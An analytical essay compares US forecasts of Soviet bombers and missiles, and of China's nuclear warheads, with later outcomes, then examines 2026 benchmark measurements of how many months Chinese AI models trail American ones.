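In April 1954, American air attachés in Moscow saw between 12 and 20 of a new jet bomber, which the Americans called the Bison, at a rehearsal for the May Day fly-past. Air Force intelligence inferred that the Soviets had built 25 to 40 of them. At another display, on 13 July 1955, the attachés counted 28, in groups of ten, nine and nine, and the analysts again assumed that about twice as many existed. This account comes from a chapter by Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

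The Soviets had probably flown the same planes past more than once. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, about ten Bisons, apparently all that then existed, circled the reviewing stand in different formations. Arms Control Wonk (2012) also describes ten planes, but says they passed six times and included another type of bomber, the Bear. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed that planes were reused. Even if they weren't, the doubling was doubtful, because a government that wants to impress foreigners may well fly every plane it has.

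Analysts based the other half of the forecast on the Fili plant in Moscow, where the Soviets built all their Bisons. They worked out the plant's floor space from wartime German aerial photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts and that its output would rise along a "learning curve", a rule American manufacturers used to predict how production increases as a plant gains experience. They also assumed that a second plant would open once the first reached its peak. On these assumptions, the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s.

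That total matched a separate estimate from American targeting studies, which suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to hit all the American targets that analysts believed they wanted to hit. The match seemed to confirm the total, but Kaplan argues that analysts judged evidence about the factory partly by whether it fitted their view of Soviet aims.

In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, and forecast 400 and 300 by mid-1959, which would have required adding nearly 180 heavy bombers a year. The estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), warns that these were forces the Soviet Union "could acquire". The drafters thought the Soviets would probably acquire them, but had no confidence that they would do so by mid-1959. They also admitted having too little intelligence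 to estimate how large a bomber force the Soviets planned.

The forecasts soon fell. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House staff, compares the 1957 and 1958 figures. The figures cover heavy bombers and tankers, though the Air Force held that those for 1957 covered only bombers.

| Date of forecast | Heavy bombers in 1959 | Heavy bombers in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
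| March 1956 | 700 | Not given |
| 1957 | 250–450 | 400–600 |
| 1958 | 100–150 | 100–200 |

According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the Soviets never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers.

The correction began when CIA economists under Ed Proctor studied the tail numbers of Bisons in the attachés' photographs. The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but its economists could study Soviet military spending, and they knew how to read factory markings. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the plant was building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

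The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. If the plant had built ten planes at a time, and the attachés had photographed planes at random, about half the numbers should have ended in 5 to 9. The chance of seeing no such numbers among five planes would be 1 in 32, and among ten planes about 1 in 1,000. The objection was reasonable at first, but it weakened with every new photograph. Other markings showed when each plane was made, and the time between batches was too short for the plant to have built the missing planes.

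Halving the batch size used in the forecast would have cut it from 400 Bisons to 200, but the Soviets built fewer than 100. Much of the remaining error therefore came from assuming that output would keep rising. Soviet leaders apparently were never satisfied with the Bison, and by the late 1950s they preferred missiles. By then the air show had helped American advocates of air power push for faster US bomber production.

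### The missile forecasts and what the Soviets deployed

The first forecasts of when the Soviets would have an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) were among the most accurate. From October 1954 to March 1957, the NIEs dated the first operational Soviet ICBMs to 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers fairly close. The Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. By December the agencies had moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought the Soviets could have 500 missiles two years after that. The launches showed that Soviet rockets worked, but were much weaker evidence of how many the Soviets would build.

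Kaplan is right that the belief in a large Soviet force outlasted the evidence that had first supported it. He believes that Air Force intelligence simply changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. This slightly oversimplifies what happened, because the 1957 National Intelligence Estimate still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers, and the agencies did not cut that forecast until 1958.

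The table compares the main forecasts with the numbers analysts later established. Those later numbers come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. The 1957 and 1958 forecasts are for missiles, and the later forecasts are for missiles on launchers, ready to fire.

| Date of forecast | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | – | Up to 500 | – | – |
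| 1958 | – | – | 500 (during 1962, possibly 1961) | – |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | – | 10–25 (as of September) | – | 75–125 |
| **Actual** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961, only 16 months ahead, was at least 35 times too high. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 was correct.

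### What the Soviets could build and what they would build

Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968, blamed the errors mainly on a lack of evidence. American analysts could monitor missile tests, but they knew almost nothing about production or deployment. Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the NIEs, wrote in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers because the evidence was so poor. He felt he had no choice, because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) contains both documents.

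Analysts had no evidence of what the Soviets were building, so they worked from what they thought the Soviets needed. In NIE 11-8-59, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 could severely damage the bases of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. The Soviets could reach that number only through a crash programme. The analysts saw no sign of one, so they forecast 140 to 200. This lower forecast was still largely a calculation of what Soviet industry could do. Parkinson and Potter explain that 140 matched the output of one missile factory and 200 the output of two.

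In January 1960 the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senators were suspicious because his predecessor had warned the year before that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearings, asked why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, answered that the new estimates reflected better evidence as well as a new yardstick.

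The change made sense, but it required analysts to know Soviet plans, and they missed the decision that mattered most. Around 1958, Soviet leaders chose to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, the SS-6, and wait for a smaller replacement. The SS-6 used a very cold propellant that could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. But it was a good rocket, and the Soviets kept testing it and using it to launch spacecraft. Analysts took the tests as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

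By August 1958 the Soviets had test-fired only six ICBMs, which should have cast doubt on the forecast. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, knew from experience that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready. He inferred that the CIA must be missing Soviet tests, and his friend Senator Stuart Symington took the complaint to President Eisenhower. Over the next few months, Dulles and his staff concluded instead that the forecast was wrong.

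Forecasters still revised the forecast less than the evidence warranted. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July, but the Soviets had carried out only 15 by late August. The panel decided that the programme was "deliberate", not a crash effort, yet thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

By 1960 the lack of evidence for Soviet missile deployment was hard to explain away. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that deploying 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. An interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and reported in April that the only operational one was the test range at Tyuratam. This contradicted a National Intelligence Estimate issued two months earlier, according to the NSA's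 *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

The agencies kept their forecasts high because American spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union. According to Stoertz, they reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show a lack of deployment. A search that finds nothing should still lower the odds, although their reasoning holds for places where nobody has looked. Suppose an analyst had thought a large programme as likely as not, and had expected an 80 percent chance of finding at least one site by April 1960 if it existed. After finding none, the analyst should have put the chance of a large programme at about one in six.

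### How the services differed

The agencies disagreed most openly in August 1960. The Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, while the CIA forecast 400 and the Army and Navy 200. These forecasts followed the services' interests, as views about the first Soviet bomb had. A large Soviet force would justify the several thousand ICBMs that the Air Force wanted, and the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money.

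The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, believed that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority", not just the ability to deter an American attack. He also thought Soviet missiles were more accurate than the other agencies did, so that 185 on launchers would be enough to threaten Strategic Air Command's bases in 1961. He had no better evidence of deployment than anyone else, though neither claim was absurd.

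SAC's own intelligence officers went further, briefing that the Soviets had already deployed ICBMs and were hiding them in barns and medieval monasteries. On that theory, photographs that showed no missiles could not rule out a deployment, and any monastery in them was a possible hiding place.

The Army and Navy were closest, but they deserve only moderate credit. In February 1960 they put the Soviet force in mid-1961 at about 140, which was near the bottom of the agreed range but 35 times the true number. Their August forecast of 200 for mid-1963 was still more than twice the true number. The other agencies also had reason to distrust the Navy, whose intelligence office had continued for years to doubt that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

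The Air Force and the CIA disagreed over numbers, but this had little effect on the date of greatest danger. The Air Force thought the Soviets would be able to damage most of SAC's bases by mid-1961, while the CIA's lower forecast implied they could do so later that year. Either forecast would have given planners worried about a successful surprise attack almost the same reason to hurry. Only the Army and Navy forecast was low enough to remove the danger, because the United States expected to have missiles in hardened shelters and on submarines by the time the Soviets could build enough ICBMs.

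### The Gaither Report and the 1960 election

The people who brought the forecasts to policymakers often did not know how weak the forecasts were. In November 1957 a committee of outside experts, first chaired by Rowan Gaither, warned the president that SAC could be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs by 1959. Paul Nitze, whose group had picked 1954 as the critical year, helped write the committee's report, which recommended raising the planned American force from 80 ICBMs to 600 and spending billions of dollars on fallout shelters. Kaplan points out that the committee could not have known how the missile forecast had replaced the failing bomber forecast.

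Albert Wohlstetter made a more careful argument in a January 1959 article, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He argued that the United States could deter an attack only if enough of its forces would survive one to strike back, so comparing the two countries' total forces was irrelevant. This is a sound way to think about the danger, which could exist even if the Soviets had no more missiles than the United States.

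RAND's conclusions depended on the Soviets having many missiles. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested those conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. From 1959 they received their estimates through the Air Force and did not know how low some other agencies' estimates were. Varying an assumption is useful only if the range includes the true value, and their lowest case was nearly 40 times the Soviet force of 1961.

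When talk of a missile gap spread in 1958, President Eisenhower asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster found that the bomber forecasts had assumed a second factory and production rates that never materialised, which made Eisenhower more confident in resisting the new alarm. Many of the same people had made the missile forecasts in much the same way, so the earlier mistake was a reason to doubt them, though not proof that they were wrong.

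Eisenhower could not explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2, the spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. His Democratic critics, including Symington, Johnson and John F. Kennedy, mostly heard the Air Force's figures.

Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July, as Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles*, so he was not completely uninformed. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department. The intelligence agencies estimated only Soviet forces, although measuring a gap required estimates of both sides' forces.

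The size of any missile gap also depended on how many missiles the United States would have. As of late 1957, the Air Force was due to have 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. The later forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs would put the Soviets ahead by two or three to one, but they actually had four, which would give the United States a lead of 16 to one.

Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force in 1960, because nobody had yet proved it wrong. That seems fair, since even the lowest official forecast for mid-1963 was 200 missiles. But Kennedy was wrong to present one side of an unresolved dispute as fact, which some Air Force officers had encouraged politicians to do.

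### What satellites changed

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph two suspected ICBM sites, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped. In August an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which held more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had produced.

The photographs were blurry at first, and for another year analysts were unsure whether the missiles did not exist or had just not been photographed. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing when he claimed to have a large missile force. The CIA did not rely on his word alone, but that summer satellite photographs revealed three ICBM sites under construction and showed that many other suspected sites were not ICBM sites. In September the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to 10 to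 25 launchers, though the Air Force still put it at about 50.

Satellites also improved the forecasts, because analysts could spot a missile site while it was still being built. For the September estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they had good coverage of a little more than half the likely areas and had found three sites, and possibly a fourth. They therefore assumed that six to eight were under way and that the Soviets would start two to four more by the end of the year. Each site had eight launchers and took 18 months to two years to finish.

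At the low end, eight sites would add 64 launchers to an existing force of 10, for a total of 74. At the high end, 12 sites would add 96 to a force of 25, for a total of 121. The analysts rounded these totals to 75 and 125. The Soviets actually had 91. The method worked because anything that would be ready by mid-1963 was already under construction or soon would be, but it was much less useful for projecting the force in 1966.

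The American build-up continued after the end of the missile gap. Kennedy had already speeded up the submarine-launched Polaris missile and expanded production capacity for the Minuteman ICBM in the spring of 1961. Bird and Bird credit the September estimate with giving the government a firmer basis for deciding what to buy in 1962 and 1963. The Air Force never got the several thousand ICBMs it wanted, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. By that account, the forecast had lasting effects because the production programmes continued after it was abandoned.

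### Forecasts that were too low

The Soviet ICBM force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965, and some American officials concluded that Moscow had accepted inferiority. McNamara said in 1965 that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to compete. The Soviets then began deploying a third generation of missiles and reached about 1,450 launchers in 1971, an average increase of roughly 200 a year. By then they had more ICBMs than the United States.

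In June 1961 the Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 ICBMs in 1966, a number it reached five years later than that. The Air Force also predicted 550 for mid-1963, six times the actual number. Its view of Soviet ambitions looks more accurate in hindsight than its numbers, but a forecast that is wrong by five years is of little use for deciding how much to build in a given year.

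Wohlstetter returned to the subject in *Foreign Policy* in 1974 to test the common belief that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces and so drove the arms race. He collected 51 forecasts of Soviet bombers and missile launchers that defense secretaries had published since 1962, and compared them with the forces the Soviets later had. In 42 cases, the Soviets ended up with more than the top of the forecast range.

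This disproves the claim that American forecasts were always too high, but it is weaker evidence that forecasters were habitually too low. Many of the 51 forecasts concerned the same few years of Soviet growth, so they repeated a handful of errors. Wohlstetter also started his count just after the missile gap had collapsed. If he had started in 1956, he would have included the worst overestimates of the period.

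The missile gap may have made analysts more reluctant to predict another surge, though this is hard to prove. A simpler explanation is that satellites showed them what the Soviets had begun to build, but they had no comparable evidence of what Moscow would start in three or four years. Instead, they relied on assumptions about Soviet intentions, which shifted from ambition in the 1950s to restraint in the 1960s.

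### Team B and the window of vulnerability

By the mid-1970s critics were accusing the CIA of complacency. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outsiders see the same secret evidence that the agency's analysts used and write a competing estimate. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, known as "Team B", and Paul Nitze was a member. Team B concluded that the National Intelligence Estimates had focused too much on counting weapons and too little on Soviet aims, and that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

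The complaint about method was partly justified, since Wohlstetter had just shown how badly the agencies had misjudged Soviet plans in the 1960s. But several of Team B's own estimates were far too high. It thought the Soviets might have about 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It also found no sign that the Soviets had a new way of detecting submarines without listening for them, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. Air Force analysts had reasoned the same way in 1960 about missile sites they had not found.

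Team B's supporters helped to popularise the idea of a new period of danger, the "window of vulnerability". They expected that by the early 1980s the Soviets would have enough accurate warheads to destroy almost all American ICBMs in their silos, and that the danger would last until the United States deployed less vulnerable weapons. Ronald Reagan used the idea in his 1980 presidential campaign, and his administration cited it in support of the MX, a large new ICBM.

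The CIA accepted part of this forecast. In April 1981 its analysts wrote that Soviet missiles could in theory destroy most of the warheads on American land-based missiles throughout the decade, and that the threat would be greatest in the early 1980s. They added that even then the United States could carry out a massive retaliatory strike. It also had bombers and submarines, so losing its ICBMs would not have left it defenceless. Judged by Wohlstetter's test of what would survive an attack, the United States was less vulnerable than the phrase "window of vulnerability" suggested.

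The MX missile also did little to fix the vulnerability that had justified it. After years of argument about how to hide the MX, the government put 50 of them in old Minuteman silos, starting in 1986, where they were the same kind of fixed target as the missiles before them. The errors in forecasting had meanwhile changed direction again, from understatement to overstatement. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces and found that since the mid-1970s it had generally overstated how fast Moscow would modernise them.

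### Forecasts for other countries

The Soviet record covers one rival, and the same few agencies made most of the forecasts. In a broader 2014 study of US estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programmes, the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount also found that analysts had overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others.

Forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb were too high for a long time. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, five had declared arsenals, India had tested a device, and Israel almost certainly had weapons. Kennedy was not simply wrong, because he was describing a possibility, and the alarm helped produce the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The accuracy of a warning is hard to judge when it leads governments to act. This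 is less of a problem for forecasts of the bomber and missile gaps, because the Soviets had decided for their own reasons not to build many Bisons or SS-6s.

### China's warheads in 2030

The Pentagon has mostly raised its forecasts of China's nuclear arsenal. In 2020 it expected China to at least double a stockpile in the low 200s over the next ten years, which implied a little over 400 warheads by 2030. In 2021 it raised the forecast for 2030 to at least 1,000. By 2022 it reported that China had already passed 400, about eight years ahead of the first forecast. It has since kept the figure of more than 1,000 for 2030, even after reporting slower growth. China had about 620 warheads at the start of 2026 and would have to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030, nearly four times the 20 or so that the Stockholm institute counted for 2025.

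Analysts of China have better evidence than analysts of the Soviet Union had in 1957. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite photographs found about 320 new missile silos in three fields. As in 1961, analysts can estimate fairly well from construction how many launchers a rival will have within a few years. But the Pentagon is forecasting warheads, and a photograph of a closed silo does not show whether there is a missile inside or how many warheads it carries. If China put a missile in every silo, the 320 silos would hold 320 warheads at one per missile, or 960 at three. China could also leave many silos empty to make an attacker waste weapons, so the forecast still depends on a judgement about Chinese plans.

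American officials and advisers cite the projection to argue for the Sentinel ICBM, the Columbia-class submarine, the B-21 bomber and a new nuclear cruise missile for the Navy. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress went further and called for changes to the size or make-up of the planned US force, because the country would soon face two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China.

These proposals depend on the forecast date to different degrees. The Pentagon was planning Sentinel, Columbia and the B-21 well before it raised its forecast in 2021, mainly because the missiles, submarines and bombers they would replace were getting old. There would be a case for those programmes even if China stopped at 620 warheads. The case for a larger American arsenal depends far more on the forecast, and would be much weaker if China were still adding only 20 warheads a year in 2030.

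## How far Chinese AI trails, and when it might catch up

AI capability has no standard unit, such as the warhead for nuclear forces, and two respected measurements of China's lag, published within three weeks of each other in spring 2026, differed widely. In April, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", in the words of State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*. On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, put China's strongest model about eight months behind.

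Stanford and CAISI disagreed mainly because Stanford's headline figure reflects which model's answers people prefer, while CAISI looked at which tasks the models could complete.

### Stanford's 2.7 percent

Stanford took its figure from Arena, a website where users send the same request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the lower rating.

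Arena ratings work like chess ratings. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning, and it gives the chance that one model beats the other:

**chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))**

With a difference of 39 points, users would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 percent of comparisons, leaving ties aside.

The 2.7 percent has no such interpretation, because the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Without changing any model's chance of winning, Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating, which would make the same gap 1.6 percent, or subtract 1,000, which would make it 8.4 percent.

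A 56 percent win rate shows that users often find the two models about equally good. But Arena would record the same rate if users were evenly split on 89 percent of requests and preferred the American model on all of the other 11 percent. If those were the hardest requests, the American model could be far more capable and still have only a small lead in the ratings.

The Next Web compares the 2.7 percent gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures came from benchmarks, which are standard tests, so the comparison mixes test scores with user ratings. Comparing only Arena ratings is fairer, and it shows that the American lead grew in the year after February 2025. That month, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trailed the leading American model by only 0.4 percent, or about six points, according to the summary in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity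 in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

### CAISI's eight months

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April, on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives six of the results, as the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 97 |
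| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 81 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |

Both models score close to the maximum on the tests in the first two rows, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. Looking only at those rows would make it seem that China had nearly caught up. A plain average of all nine tests would mix these easy ones with hard ones, so it would depend heavily on how many of each the tester happened to include.

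CAISI instead used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It rates each model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale. The formula is the same as Arena's, except that each model is matched against a task instead of another model. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, so a task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty.

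GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 by this method, and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. How large the gap between them appears depends on the difficulty of the test. According to the formula, GPT-5.5 should solve 99 percent of tasks with a difficulty of 400 and DeepSeek V4 should solve 91 percent, a gap of 8 percentage points. At a difficulty of 1,000, they should solve 82 and 24 percent, a gap of 58 points.

To express the lag in months, CAISI looked for the American model that DeepSeek V4 most resembled. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report made its model look roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. The same model was therefore two months behind on the benchmarks its maker had selected and eight months behind on CAISI's. I would trust CAISI's figure more, 

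because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of the nine were not public.

CAISI may have a motive to make China look weak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* records that when CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raises the same suspicion, noting that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while an independent index showed a fairly steady one. CAISI's next result, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), eases this suspicion a little. It judged that a Chinese model from June 2026 matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

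### How Epoch turns a score into months

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply scores rise as models improve. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Epoch calculates the lag for each day. It takes the best Chinese score up to that day, finds the last day when the best American score was no higher, and counts the days between the two. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

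The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops suddenly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, by which time the lag had reached 14 months. News stories and government evaluations tend to follow Chinese releases, so they usually report the lag at its shortest.

An analyst can also estimate the lag in months by dividing the gap in points by the rate at which the best American models improve. If they gain 15 points a year, a gap of eight points is 6.4 months. If they gain 24, the same gap is 4 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink when American progress speeds up, even though the Chinese models are no closer in capability.

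The speed of progress is hard to estimate. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's score on Epoch's index was rising by 25 points a year. Excluding one model, Mythos Preview, lowered the estimate to 18.1. An eight-point gap would be a lag of 3.8 months at the first rate and 5.3 months at the second.

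The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. In a later analysis, Epoch AI compared closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points, which Epoch converted to a lag of four months. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

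### What the scores miss

All these methods date American models from their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally first. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, perhaps in an earlier version, from 24 February 2026. The public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, in June, three and a half months later. Chinese companies seem to release their models sooner after finishing them. In December 2026 ChinaTalk added two months to Epoch's average for this reason, making the lag about nine months. The two-month figure is a personal estimate, but adding some time is probably right.

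According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies also routinely train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and several buy training data for the ones on which they trail. This would have little effect on the gap if American and Chinese companies did it equally, but Epoch suspects that they don't, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. Its maker, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it solved 42 percent of the work on CAISI's private PortBench, against 60 percent for the older Opus 4.6.

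Smaller choices can also change a score. For the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 instructions that Z.ai had written, and the model scored 5 to 10 percent lower without them. A tester using a standard prompt would have reported a wider gap.

### Kimi K3

The announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 showed how much one release can shift opinion about China's lag. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Until then, American officials and executives had relied on estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

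Good evidence supported the excitement about Kimi K3. It was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard, and it ranked third in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks, where Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of those benchmarks tested vision or the use of software tools to carry out tasks, and none of the 35 tested hacking, biology or long documents. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

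scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways.

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis, distance between national trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch's index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch's index, distance between national trend lines | 6.1 |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of index. Artificial Analysis weights each benchmark by hand and gives more than half of the total weight to short coding jobs and tool use, which are Kimi K3's strengths. Its index is therefore a reasonable guide to everyday usefulness but a poorer one to general ability. The trend lines give longer lags because they discount an unusually good model's score as partly luck.

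British and American government testers found a larger gap in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in web browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The testers used only a few benchmarks and called the results preliminary.

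thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. Kimi K3's fall to ninth on Artificial Analysis by mid-September supported the more cautious readings. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken it, so its ranking in July partly reflected good timing.

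### Results from the autumn of 2026

Later measurements continued to differ. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that the latest figure came from LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so a percentage gap is meaningful here, but its size depends on what the analyst counts. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, and the gap between those shortfalls is 14 percent.

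By late November the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the wide gap partly to better American models and partly to a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates its scores. It also cites an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

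Earlier in the year, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Given this and the CAISI and Epoch results, the best-supported estimate for 2026 is a lag of roughly four to eight months by public release. It is less clear whether the lag was shrinking, because the two British ranges overlap and some of the fall could come from faster progress at the frontier. thezvi made the second point about Kimi K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

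### Forecasts of when China will catch up

Few people who warn that China is catching up give a date. The forecasts below are specific enough to check, or will be.

| Forecast | Date | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company leads a major general leaderboard (State of AI Report) | By October 2026 | Kimi K3 reached third on Artificial Analysis in July |
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on Artificial Analysis (scaling01) | February 2027 | Moonshot 47, Anthropic 65 |
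| Chinese models pass American ones on Artificial Analysis (scaling01) | Late 2027 | Still well behind |
| A Chinese model matches Mythos Preview on Epoch's index (scaling01) | March 2027 | Forecast date not yet reached |
| Chinese models pass American ones on Epoch's index (scaling01) | Never, on current trends | Still behind |

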